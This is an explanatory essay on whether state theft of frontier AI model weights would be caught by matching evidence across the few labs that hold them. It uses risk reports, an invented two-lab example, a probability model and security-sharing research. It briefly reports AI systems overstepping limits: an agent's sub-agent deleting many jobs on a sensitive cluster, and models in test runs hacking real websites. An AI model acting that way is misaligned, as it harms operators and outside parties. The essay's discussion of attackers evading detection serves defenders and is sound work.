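# Whether theft of AI model weights would show as a pattern across a few frontier developers

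## How one victim's evidence exposes another, and why AI labs may differ

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models and hold their weights, which a foreign intelligence service has good reasons to want. In other industries, investigators have often uncovered state hacking because one group attacked many similar organisations with the same tools, so evidence found at one victim led them to the others. This method may not work for frontier developers because there are very few of them.

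### What a thief would take

For its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research institute with long ties to US national security work, interviewed 32 experts. The study argues for guarding the weights above everything else because they condense all the expensive parts of making a model: the data, the research and the months of computing. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and training costs have long since passed both figures. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

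A thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines also avoids the developer's controls, such as monitoring use, blocking some requests and closing accounts. A state would probably value this most for hacking. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in September 2026 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen was writing about threats to China and did not allege that anyone had used either model against it, but a spy agency that rates a rival's models this highly has an obvious motive to obtain one.

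Stolen weights lose value over time. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year in November 2025, according to that month's update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A thief therefore gains a lead of months. But other ways of getting a closed model's abilities are becoming harder. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic expects theft to grow more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, according to a security blogger's summary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

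Copying model weights leaves the originals unchanged and the developer's model still running, so the traces of a theft are indirect, such as a record that an account read the weight files, a login from an unusual place, or more outgoing data than usual. The size of the files helps the defender. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" and lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its controls because they make a large transfer slower and easier to detect. If the files total two terabytes, copying them out takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and about half a year at one megabit per second. A patient thief can therefore make the transfer less noticeable by slowing it down, but this gives the developer more time to discover the intrusion for another reason.

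*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an accident that shows how far discovery can depend on visible damage. An employee whose AI use the company did not log set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. One of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of jobs. The accident was discovered through this deletion, which an intruder copying files would not have caused. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

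RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Those leaks became known because copies appeared online, whereas an intelligence service would keep its copy to itself.

### Matching evidence between two targets

Cross-victim correlation means finding or confirming an intrusion by matching evidence from one target with evidence from another. An invented case with two developers, Alder and Birch, illustrates the steps.

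An engineer at Alder hears from a recruiter for a small investment firm. After two friendly calls, the engineer downloads a coding test that contains a hidden program. Every six hours, the program contacts an outside server whose domain name resembles that of a software-update service. Three weeks later, an analyst at Alder notices that one laptop keeps contacting a domain that no other machine in the company uses.

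The analyst takes the program apart and records whatever might turn up elsewhere: the domain, the file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents), the recruiter's name and photograph, and the six-hour rhythm. Each is a linking trait, meaning something that suggests a single actor when it is seen at two targets. The domain and the fingerprint are also indicators of compromise, because another company can search for them directly. The rhythm and the recruiter's manner are much harder to search for, but they are also harder for the actor to change. The actor can buy a new domain for a few dollars but would need months to develop a new way of working.

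Alder passes its list to Birch. Birch's security team searches its stored network logs and finds that one laptop looked up the domain on four days, two months earlier. The lookups raised no alarm at the time because four among many millions are too ordinary to stand out at one organisation. Combined with Alder's evidence, they justify taking the laptop away and examining everything its owner's account has touched.

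This process can easily fail. Alder's analyst might be on holiday, Alder might clean the laptop and tell nobody, or Birch might delete its logs after 30 days. A match can also mislead if the trait is an address that thousands of innocent customers of a hosting company share, or if the recruiter is real and recruits for everyone. The process also depends on the actor reusing the same linking traits from one target to the next. If the actor had registered a new domain for Birch, the search would have found nothing.

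In July 2026, one frontier developer's disclosure led another to check its own records, though no theft was involved. OpenAI disclosed a failure in the testing of its models. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its stored test transcripts and found similar incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports 141,006 test runs with unintended open access to the internet, with three incidents of models hacking real websites. The case is only partly encouraging for detecting theft, because OpenAI had made its failure public, Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and nobody was trying to hide the evidence.

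Birch's logs are the least safe assumption in the example. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, still lists comprehensive, centralised records of the company's critical AI development work as a goal, with a target date of January 1, 2027. Evidence can also be hard to share. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic uses its own internal names to track the actors it catches abusing its models, and those names are of no use to another company without the traits that identify each actor.

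### Targeting, entry and theft

A match can support three quite different findings, and news coverage tends to run them together.

The recruiter's message in a Birch inbox would show that someone is targeting the company, whether or not the recipient replied. So would a newly registered domain that imitates Birch's login page. The companies already act as if they are targets. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign espionage. In the same article, the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider compares the targeting of big technology companies to that of countries.

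Entry means that the actor has got inside the company's systems. Evidence of it has to come from inside too, as either a hostile program that ran on a company machine or a login with stolen credentials. Birch's four lookups are not quite enough to show entry, because they could have come from a hostile program or from a careful employee who opened a link in a browser and closed it again. Investigators would have to examine the laptop to find out which.

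To establish theft, investigators need evidence that the weights left the developer's systems. This would usually be a record of an account reading the weight files, together with an outgoing transfer of about the right size, but a copy in someone else's hands would also be enough. If the records are missing and no copy has been found, nobody knows whether the weights were stolen.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them query Anthropic's models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no weights were involved, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A count of "breaches at AI labs" that included this kind of unauthorised use through a supplier would be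 a poor measure of how safe the weights are.

Correlation is also much better at showing that a lab was targeted than at showing that its weights were stolen. A shared domain can prove targeting, and investigators can use it to identify which machine to check for entry. But if Alder establishes that its weights were stolen, Birch learns only what the actor is after and how it moved through Alder's network. Birch needs its own records to determine whether its weights were stolen too.

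### How many organisations hold frontier weights

The answer depends on where one draws two lines, one for "frontier" and one for "hold".

RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. Under a strict reading, three developers qualify in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A looser reading adds companies with somewhat weaker closed models, such as xAI, and raises the count to perhaps half a dozen, though there is no agreed cutoff. Developers that publish their weights don't count, however good their models are, because anyone can download those weights without stealing them.

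Cloud companies have copies as well. Anthropic's February inventory lists Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as through Anthropic directly. Adding these hosts to the three developers gives five organisations, since Google is in both groups. Whether a host holds the weights depends on whether its staff could reach the files, and people disagree about how to treat those staff. Anthropic's policy exempts "insiders" from the attackers it must stop, but the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this exemption does not cover employees of Amazon or Google. On that reading, Anthropic has to secure its weights against its own hosts' staff. The number of places to guard is also growing as developers add computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

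The number of potential victims can also shrink. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic uses a system called Model 2 heavily for its own work and has no plans to release it. A thief who wants that model would target only Anthropic and perhaps the cloud provider that hosts it.

When one victim discovers a theft, others can check whether the same actor has stolen from them too. This works well when there are many potential victims. Here the potential victims are between one and about eight frontier developers, which leaves few chances for anybody to catch the actor first. A simple probability model can quantify this disadvantage.

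### Why a lab may not notice alone

This matters because recent evidence suggests that not every developer could catch a state intruder unaided. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which grades developers by the kind of attacker they can keep from taking their weights. Level 3 is enough against criminal gangs and other groups without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attackers who work for governments.

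Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has looked into how the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither is "even fully" at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise grade, because an outsider cannot see which alarms exist or how quickly anyone answers them.

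The larger point still fails, because Anthropic itself concedes it. In February Anthropic wrote that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target it, and that stopping such attackers would take more security investment than it had yet made. In August it again excluded state attackers who chain together software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard of security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that six of the ten controls listed in August carry caveats, and that Anthropic redacted all of those caveats.

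These admissions are about preventing theft. A lab could fail to keep an intruder out and still find the traces a month later. But an attacker who can use unknown flaws to get past a lab's defenses has a fair chance of evading detection too, and nobody has published a figure for how often a frontier developer would notice a theft.

The gap will not close quickly either. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting employees' access, both of which could slow model development. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

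### Two competing answers

That leaves the evidence from other targets, and there are two opposite expectations about what it would contain.

Frontier AI developers share too many people and suppliers for an actor to keep its operations against them separate. They hire from the same small pool of engineers and rent computers from the same cloud providers. An actor who works through a person, supplier, recruiter or cloud service connected to more than one developer leaves traces at several companies, even when it wants the weights of only one. Some observed approaches to AI staff and suppliers suggest that actors do work this way. Evidence found at one developer would then expose the same actor at another.

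Model weights are so valuable, and so few labs hold them, that a state may be willing to start afresh for each lab, with a new domain, new malware and a new recruiter. In such a bespoke operation, the attacker uses its tools and infrastructure against only one victim. If the same actor were inside the networks of two labs, Alder and Birch, then Birch could receive Alder's complete list of indicators within the hour, search years of perfect logs and still find nothing.

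## What a simple probability model says about few victims

Suppose one actor has entered the networks of several organisations, including Birch, the invented lab from the earlier example. Birch's own staff may notice the intruder, or another victim may notice and pass on evidence that Birch can search for. A short formula can compare these two ways of finding out.

The values used below are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for frontier developers. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that a rough model can still show which of two designs is better, or which quantity matters most, over a wide range of values. They concede that statistics can hardly predict a one-off attack by a hostile government.

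### The formula

The model needs four symbols:

- k is the number of organisations the actor has entered, including Birch.
- d is the chance that any one of them notices the intrusion by itself.
- s is the chance that a find at one victim reaches the others.
- r is the chance that the actor reused its linking traits and that the other victims can still search for them.

Birch notices by itself with chance d. If it doesn't, it needs one of the other k − 1 victims to notice. All of them miss the intrusion with chance (1 − d)^(k−1), so at least one notices with chance 1 − (1 − d)^(k−1). The find must then reach Birch, and the traits must be ones that Birch can look for. Putting this together:

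Birch's chance of learning of its intrusion = d + (1 − d) × s × r × [1 − (1 − d)^(k−1)]

With five victims, d = 0.1, s = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the four victims other than Birch all miss the intrusion 66% of the time, so at least one of them notices it 34% of the time. Multiplying by s and r gives 16.5%. Birch needs this help only in the 90% of cases where it has noticed nothing itself, so the other victims add about 15 percentage points to Birch's own 10%, for a total of about 25%.

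The same calculation with r = 0.05 describes an actor that almost always builds new tools for each victim.

| Organisations entered (k) | Birch's chance if reuse is common (r = 0.6) | Birch's chance if reuse is rare (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 25% | 11% |
| 8 | 33% | 12% |
| 25 | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 53% | 14% |

Having few victims lowers Birch's chance, which is 18% if the victims are the three developers that meet a strict definition of "frontier" and 53% if there are a hundred victims. But whether the actor reuses its tools matters more than the number of victims. Birch's chance is higher as one of five victims of an actor that reuses its tools (25%) than as one of a hundred victims of an actor that does not (14%). Extra victims make it more likely that somebody notices a theft, but the find doesn't help Birch if the actor left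 different traits at the other victim.

This conclusion depends on treating r as a habit of the actor, which either carries its tools from victim to victim or doesn't. If the actor instead decided afresh for each pair of victims, and each finder decided separately whether to share, having many victims would give Birch many independent chances of a match. With a hundred victims and r = 0.05, Birch's chance of a match would then be about 39%. With five victims it would still be about 11%, so the choice of version hardly matters for an industry this small.

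Birch can also improve its own detection. Doubling d to 0.2 at all five victims raises Birch's chance from 25% to 43% if reuse is common, and from 11% to 22% if it is rare. Perfect sharing (s = 1) raises the 25% only to 29% and leaves the 11% almost unchanged, so against a bespoke operation nearly all of the benefit comes from each lab's own detection.

All of these figures are chances of discovering entry, not theft.

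### Counting suppliers as victims

If the actor has entered five labs and twenty suppliers that the labs share, k is 25 and Birch's chance rises to about 50%, nearly as high as with a hundred victims.

A supplier adds evidence of a pattern only if the same traits appear there and at the lab. Suppose the actor gets into a data-labelling company with a stolen password, then enters Birch with custom malware. Even if the supplier discovers the stolen password and tells everyone, Birch will find nothing to match it. A supplier that the actor never entered also adds nothing, however many labs it serves.

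The 50% also assumes that a supplier is as good as a frontier developer at noticing an intruder. If each supplier had only a 2% chance of noticing, Birch's chance would be about 34%, still well above the 25% it has without suppliers. Including many suppliers can therefore help even if each is mediocre at noticing intruders, provided the traits carry over.

### Labs that fail together

The formula treats victims' chances of noticing as independent of one another, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". Their example is a system with two versions of a program, each of which fails once in a thousand uses. If the versions failed independently, both would fail together once in a million uses. In experiments, however, they tended to fail together, and the real systems were much less reliable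 than the one-in-a-million figure.

Several labs can miss the same intruder for ordinary reasons. They may buy the same security product, which misses the same malware at every customer. They may run the same software with an unknown flaw, and an intruder who uses it may set off no alarm at any of them. We would then learn little more about the intruder from four labs missing it than from one.

Suppose instead that half of all intrusions are invisible to every victim, and that each victim has a 20% chance of noticing each of the others. On average a victim still notices 10% of intrusions, but Birch's chance with common reuse falls from 25% to 21% with five victims, and from 53% to 29% with a hundred. The drop is larger with a hundred victims because extra victims don't help against an intrusion that none of them can see. In the extreme case, where every victim notices the same tenth of intrusions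 and none notices the rest, Birch's chance is 10% however many victims there are.

*Defense in Depth* (2019) handles such dependence with a single factor, f, which multiplies the chance that two defences both fail. If two labs each miss 90% of intrusions, both miss 81% if their misses are independent. Setting f at 1.05 raises this to about 85% and nearly halves the chance that the second lab catches what the first one missed, from 10% to 5.5%. At an f of about 1.11, the second lab catches nothing that the first missed.

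The evidence on security products points both ways. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ran 1,599 malware samples through 32 antivirus engines daily for up to 30 days. They dropped the six worst engines and looked at combinations of the other 26. The engines missed different samples, so although no single engine caught everything, 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did 87% of the possible groups of five.

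These were favourable conditions, though. The samples came from decoy machines that attract malware spreading across the internet, and the testing service, VirusTotal, shares samples with antivirus companies to help them improve their products. An engine that works by recognising known files would miss a program written for one lab. VirusTotal's tools are also less varied than they appear. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) cites an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who found that 16 of the tools were closely related and that six gave nearly identical labels for 98% of the files.

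Labs could reduce the problem by deliberately using different defences. Littlewood and Strigini describe making each layer of defence strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. If Alder were especially good at spotting unusual logins and Birch at spotting unusual outgoing traffic, Alder would be more likely than the formula assumes to catch what Birch missed. Using different software may also make the intruder work harder, although *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that assuming independent flaws exaggerates the extra effort required.

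### What sharing does to the labs' own effort

So far d has stayed fixed while s varied. Economists who study security information sharing doubt that s can vary without changing d. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. When the firms share information, each gets some benefit from the other's spending and spends less itself.

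In the simplest version of the model, the cut in spending exactly cancels the gain in security. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and half of each firm's spending also helps the other. Each then spends $6.7 million and receives the equivalent of another $3.3 million from its partner, so both save money and are exactly as secure as before. In other versions, security improves or gets slightly worse. In one example, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, which the firm accepts because it saves more on security than it loses through the extra risk.

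This contradicts the formula, in which more sharing can only help. The damage this effect could do depends on reuse. Suppose five labs go from sharing nothing to s = 0.8, and all of them relax a little. If r is 0.6, Birch is still better off than with no sharing unless the labs' own detection falls from 10% to below about 3.6%. If r is 0.05, Birch is worse off once detection falls below about 8.9%. Sharing that makes labs complacent would therefore do the most harm against a careful state actor, the thief they most need to catch.

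Gordon and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that s would be close to 0.8. In their model, if each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, because a firm that shares leads its partner to spend less and gets less help in return. They assume that neither firm profits from a breach at the other, but frontier developers compete for the same customers, which if anything weakens the incentive to share.

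*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) is more hopeful. In its model, a thief prefers victims who keep quiet, because a victim known for sharing evidence makes the thief's later break-ins riskier. The paper cites a study of household burglary in which homes that looked likely to report a crime were robbed less often. But while a burglar can choose another house, a state that wants the best available model may have only one or two developers to steal from, so a reputation for sharing evidence will not do much to redirect it.

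A finder willing to share may still pass on only part of what it has. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), a survey of public reports on state-type hacking groups, found few ready-made rules for detecting the groups' malware. It suggests this is partly because of confidentiality and because attackers could use published rules to evade detection. Malware also varies so much that a general rule is hard to write. A warning without searchable traits makes Birch more alert but gives it little to look for, so s should count only finds that arrive in usable form.

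There is little evidence to settle the disagreement. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017) surveyed this literature and found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, often without empirical validation. The formula above also lacks empirical validation.

### Joining weak signals

The formula also assumes that somebody has definitely found something. Often each lab has only a weak signal, such as an odd login or an unfamiliar domain. Analysts might then compare the odd events at Alder with those at Birch, pair by pair, to judge which pairs come from the same actor.

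Suppose the prior odds that a pair has a common actor are 1 to 1,000, as with 100 related pairs and 100,000 unrelated ones. The analysts check for a trait, such as an unusual server setting, that matches in 60% of the related pairs and 1% of the unrelated pairs. A match is therefore 60 times likelier when there is a common actor, but the trait would still match in about 1,000 unrelated pairs and only 60 related ones.

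The analysts get 60 genuine matches and 1,000 false ones. The odds that any given match is genuine are therefore 0.06 to 1, and the analysts would investigate about 17 false matches for each genuine one.

The analysts now also require a match on a second trait with the same properties. This leaves 36 genuine matches and 10 false ones, or odds of 3.6 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by 60 twice gives the same result: 1/1,000 × 60 × 60 = 3.6. A match on either trait alone was nearly useless, but a match on both justifies an investigation. However, requiring both means the analysts miss 64 of the 100 related pairs.

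Multiplying by 60 a second time works only if the two traits are independent. If one popular hosting company gives all of its customers both the server setting and the second trait, anyone who has the first will also have the second. Multiplying again would then count the same evidence twice, so the odds stay at 0.06.

Rare traits avoid much of this problem. An encryption key that the actor carelessly put in two programs, for example, might also match in 60% of the related pairs but in only one of every 10,000 unrelated pairs. It would then produce 60 genuine matches and 10 false ones. That 6 to 1 ratio is better than the two common traits gave together, and the analysts would miss 40 related pairs instead of 64. But a careful actor will work hardest to avoid leaving these rare traits.

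The result depends heavily on the prior odds. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes this problem for a criminal looking for profitable victims. Clues that are right about 90% of the people they select when one person in 100 is a good target would be right about less than 1% of them if only one in 100,000 were. Labs that pool every odd event they record would face the same problem. If pooling lowered the prior odds to 1 in 100,000, the two common traits would give odds of 0.036, which is lower than one trait gave with the earlier prior. Labs need to narrow the pool first, for instance by comparing only events that involve people with access to the weights.

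Different actors can also leave the same trait at two victims. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) examined the software flaws that state-type groups exploited between 2008 and 2020 and found that roughly 35% of the groups used flaws also seen in other groups' campaigns. Finding the same flaw exploited at Alder and Birch is therefore weak evidence that one actor attacked both. Techniques can also spread quickly. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack one another with prompt injection, text written to make an AI model disobey its instructions. Many players who suffered a successful attack used it against others, often within hours. An intelligence service that finds a rival's tool in its own network has the same opportunity, though it may not behave as players in a game do.

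False matches lower the useful value of r in the formula, even if the actor reuses the same trait at all five labs.

### Whether reuse pays for the attacker

The actor at least partly controls r. Reusing tools saves money and time but makes discovery more likely. Reuse is worthwhile when these savings are greater than the added chance of discovery multiplied by the value of the access that discovery would end.

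In the five-lab example, reusing tools raises the chance that a given lab learns of its intrusion from about 11% to 25%. If new tools for one lab cost $5 million (an invented figure), building them pays when the access is worth more than about $37 million. Training a frontier model costs far more than that, so on these numbers a state would build new tools for every lab.

This argument is weaker if a state expects to copy the files before anyone notices, because discovery can end its access but can't take back the copy. The state then risks only diplomatic trouble, the loss of tools it is using elsewhere, and the loss of later gains such as the next model. These may matter much less to it than the weights, in which case reuse could be worthwhile.

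Published models of attackers mostly support the idea that attackers treat high-value targets differently. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims, from targeted ones, whose cost doubles when the number of victims doubles. For example, one spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each person could reach only 386 people for that sum.

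Herley argues that targeted attacks make sense only where value is concentrated in a few victims and the attacker can see which ones they are. Frontier weights fit both conditions very well. Herley's later article adds that scalable attacks are hard to hide, because reaching millions of people alerts defenders. Cross-victim correlation therefore most easily catches scalable attacks, which a weight thief has the least need to use. Herley is writing about criminals who must make a profit, but a state with a larger budget has even less reason to keep costs down.

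Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) explain in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* why reuse is nevertheless so common in general. Developing a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, so attackers keep using the old one until it stops working. They tested this on two million attack records and found the pattern they expected. But they limit the model to mass attackers and say that specialised groups, which tailor an attack to a few valuable targets, behave differently. So high rates of reuse across the internet are a poor guide to r for weight theft.

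Schechter and Smith's model is the closest to this problem, since their "serial thief" uses one secret exploit on victim after victim until somebody notices. They show that doubling the chance of exposure at each theft halves the exploit's value. If each theft carries a 5% risk of exposure, the thief can expect to rob 20 victims, and if the risk is 10%, only 10.

That result assumes an unlimited supply of victims. If there are only five, doubling the risk of detection lowers the expected number of thefts by less than a tenth, from about 4.5 to 4.1, because the thief usually runs out of labs before being detected. Better detection still helps the lab that detects the theft, but with so few targets it does little to reduce the value of a reusable tool.

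A state may also hold back its best tools. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker who knows that using a tool may reveal it. In the paper's example, a die rolled each year sets the value of using the tool that year. An unused tool has an 80% chance of still working the next year. If a used tool has only a 10% chance, the attacker should wait for a roll of three or more. If it has a 70% chance, the attacker should use it whatever the roll.

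Frontier weights are a high-stakes target and lose value within months, so an attacker has little reason to hold back its best tools. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their weaknesses by the attacks they see when the stakes are low, because the attacker may be saving better tools. The tools a state reuses in everyday spying may therefore not be the ones it would use to steal weights.

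New tools could also become easier to make as AI gets better at writing software. According to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, Collier, Hughes and Thomas found that AI-assisted coding had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business. But they studied its early effects on criminals, and a state has skilled programmers who can make better use of it. If new malware becomes easy to make, r will fall, and the labs will have fewer traits to match.

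### When there is only one victim

A state may need only one good set of weights. Once it has the best model, the second-best adds little, and every further lab it enters is another chance of being caught. If it stops after one lab, k is 1 and the bracket in the formula is zero, so s and r drop out and only the victim's own 10% remains.

However, an actor may need several attempts to get that one set. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an actor that tries five labs has an 83% chance of entering at least one. The other four labs may still have evidence of failed attempts, such as a recruiter's message that an engineer ignored. That evidence might give the victim a domain to search for. The formula leaves out failed attempts, so it somewhat understates what the labs can learn from each other.

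The number k counts organisations with the same traits in any industry, not only AI companies. If the actor enters a single lab through one shared supplier, k is 2 and the lab's chance is 14%. If it uses malware that it has already used against a hundred telephone companies, k is 101 and the chance is about 53%, even though no other lab has been affected.

An actor who wants only one victim is also the least likely to leave such traits. Schechter and Smith point out that an attacker interested in a single organisation does not need to spread the cost of an exploit over many victims. It can look for weaknesses in that organisation's system configuration or staffing arrangements that may exist nowhere else. A small k and a small r therefore tend to occur together. With one lab, one supplier and r at 0.05, the lab's chance is 10.4%, and almost all of it comes from the lab's own detection.

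## What studies of many targets have measured

Nobody has measured how often a state reuses its tools against frontier developers. But several research groups have collected attack records from many organisations and counted how often the same attacker appears at more than one. Their network logs cover thousands of organisations but mostly record indiscriminate attacks, while their collections of malicious emails are much smaller but include some sent by spies.

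### Attackers common to 1,700 networks

Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, compared logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise alerts about possible attacks. Of these, 1,657 belonged to volunteers who shared their logs through a project called DShield. Another 40 protected customers of a large internet provider, and three were at universities. The logs cover one to three months in 2004 and early 2005.

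About 20% of the attacking internet addresses attacked more than one network, and those addresses caused about 40% of all alerts. On an average day, about 1,500 of the addresses that attacked a network also attacked another network in the data, and 6,000 did not. A shared attacker hit ten of the 1,700 networks on average, and more than 75% of the time it reached the next one within ten minutes.

The same few networks kept sharing attackers. Katti and colleagues grouped two networks together if they had more than 10% of their attacks in common. The average network had only four to six partners in its group, 96% had fewer than ten, and the groups hardly changed over a month. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers replaced the other victims of each shared attack with random networks. The real pattern had 7.2 bits less entropy (a measure of how evenly something is spread)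 than the random one. Each bit halves the effective number of partners, so a network's shared attacks were concentrated on roughly 1/150 as many networks as chance would produce.

They then replayed the logs to measure how much partners help. In this simulation, a network queries its partners about any address that sends it 50 suspicious packets in a day, and blocks the address if the partners' combined count exceeds 1,000. They used the first 15 days of logs to assign each network to a group and the next 15 days to test the groups.

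| Partners | Shared attackers missed | Reduction in alerts | Queries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 35.5% | 0 |
| A few chosen at random | 36.7% | 37.8% | about 1.3 |
| The network's own group | 5.0% | 73.4% | about 1.3 |
| All 1,700 networks | 0% | 80.6% | 454.9 |

A network's own group caught 87% of the attackers it would have missed alone, while the same number of random partners caught 5%. This is the best evidence that a handful of partners can be enough. In these logs, the choice of partners mattered much more than their number, whereas the formula in the previous section treats all other victims as equally useful.

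Katti and colleagues found that networks that seemed to run similar software were more likely to share attackers, but networks with neighbouring internet addresses were not. In all but one of the groups of networks that shared attackers and had detailed records, a single type of attack, such as attacks on mail servers, made up more than 60% of the shared alerts. They suggest that attackers were working through lists of sites with a particular weakness. A state working through a list of companies with frontier weights might produce the same pattern.

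However, the researchers found the groups by searching everyone's logs and did not know what business most of the networks were in, so we can't tell from their results whether companies in the same industry share attackers. A frontier developer's most useful partner might be a chip designer or a telephone company.

The figures for missed attackers also leave out anyone whom all 1,700 networks together would have missed, which might well include a competent state intruder. Internet addresses are also a poor way to link attacks, because an address often belongs to a hijacked machine that the attacker can easily swap for another. Most alerts record attempts, so the study measures whether the same attackers targeted several networks and provides little evidence of whether they got in.

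### Predicting attackers from other networks' logs

Later researchers used this overlap to predict who would attack a network next. Zhang, Porras and Ullrich (2008), in *Highly Predictive Blacklisting*, gave each DShield contributor its own list of 1,000 suspicious addresses. They ranked the addresses mainly by whether they had attacked other contributors with a history similar to the recipient's.

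The similarity between two contributors was the product of two fractions: the share of the first contributor's attackers that the second also saw, and the share of the second's that the first also saw. If one contributor saw 500 attackers, the other saw 10, and five were the same, their similarity is 1% × 50%, or 0.005. If the first saw only 50 attackers, with the same five in common, it is 0.05. Multiplying the fractions keeps a contributor that sees every attacker from appearing highly similar to all the others.

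The researchers tested the new lists on more than 720 million log entries from late 2007, using five days of logs to predict the next five. The new lists correctly predicted about 123,000 attackers, summed over all contributors. Lists of the worst attackers overall predicted about 91,000, as did lists based only on each contributor's own history. The new lists were also better than the overall list at predicting attackers that a contributor had never seen before, which is the kind of warning Birch would want from Alder.

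But the method worked for only about 700 contributors, or 41% of the total. The others had sent too few reports or had no useful overlap with anyone. A frontier developer facing one careful intruder would be more like these excluded contributors, because the intruder may produce only a few odd events in months. Even for the 700, only roughly 18% of the listed addresses attacked in the following five days. After a week, the lists made almost 30% fewer correct predictions.

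Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018), in *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, looked at false alarms, which earlier work had mostly ignored. They used 15 days of DShield logs from May 2015 to compare several ways for 70 organisations at a time to share data. A method that pooled everyone's logs nearly doubled the number of correct predictions but increased wrong ones between 5-fold and 50-fold. The F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of predictions that are correct, fell from 0.26 when each organisation worked alone to 0.14 with pooled logs.

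A more selective method did better. The researchers formed groups of about six organisations with similar attackers, and each organisation shared only information about attackers that its partner had also seen. Correct predictions rose by 27% and wrong ones by 33%, and the F1 score reached 0.30. About 19% of the predictions were right, compared with 18% without sharing. Some of the wrong predictions may be harmless, because Melis and colleagues count an address as a false alarm even if it belongs to a real attacker who did not return that day.

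Sharing only the attackers that participants have in common also means that nobody receives a warning about an attacker they have not already seen. This kind of sharing could still have worked for Birch, whose logs already contained the domain that Alder found. But Birch had not flagged those four lookups as suspicious, so the two companies would have had to compare their entire logs, including thousands of harmless domains that both use. Melis and colleagues measured false alarms in data that somebody had already marked as hostile, and raw logs would probably produce more of them.

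### Emails written for their victims

Targeted attacks are so rare that most organisations can't study them from their own data alone. Lee and Lewis (2011) report in *Clustering Disparate Attacks* that Symantec.cloud, which filtered email for 32,000 customers, saw about 500,000 malicious emails a day, of which roughly one in 5,000 was targeted. That is about 100 targeted emails a day, or one per customer every 320 days on average, though Lee and Lewis add that some organisations receive them frequently. To find them, the company first removed attacks it had seen in many copies, then analysed the rest partly by hand.

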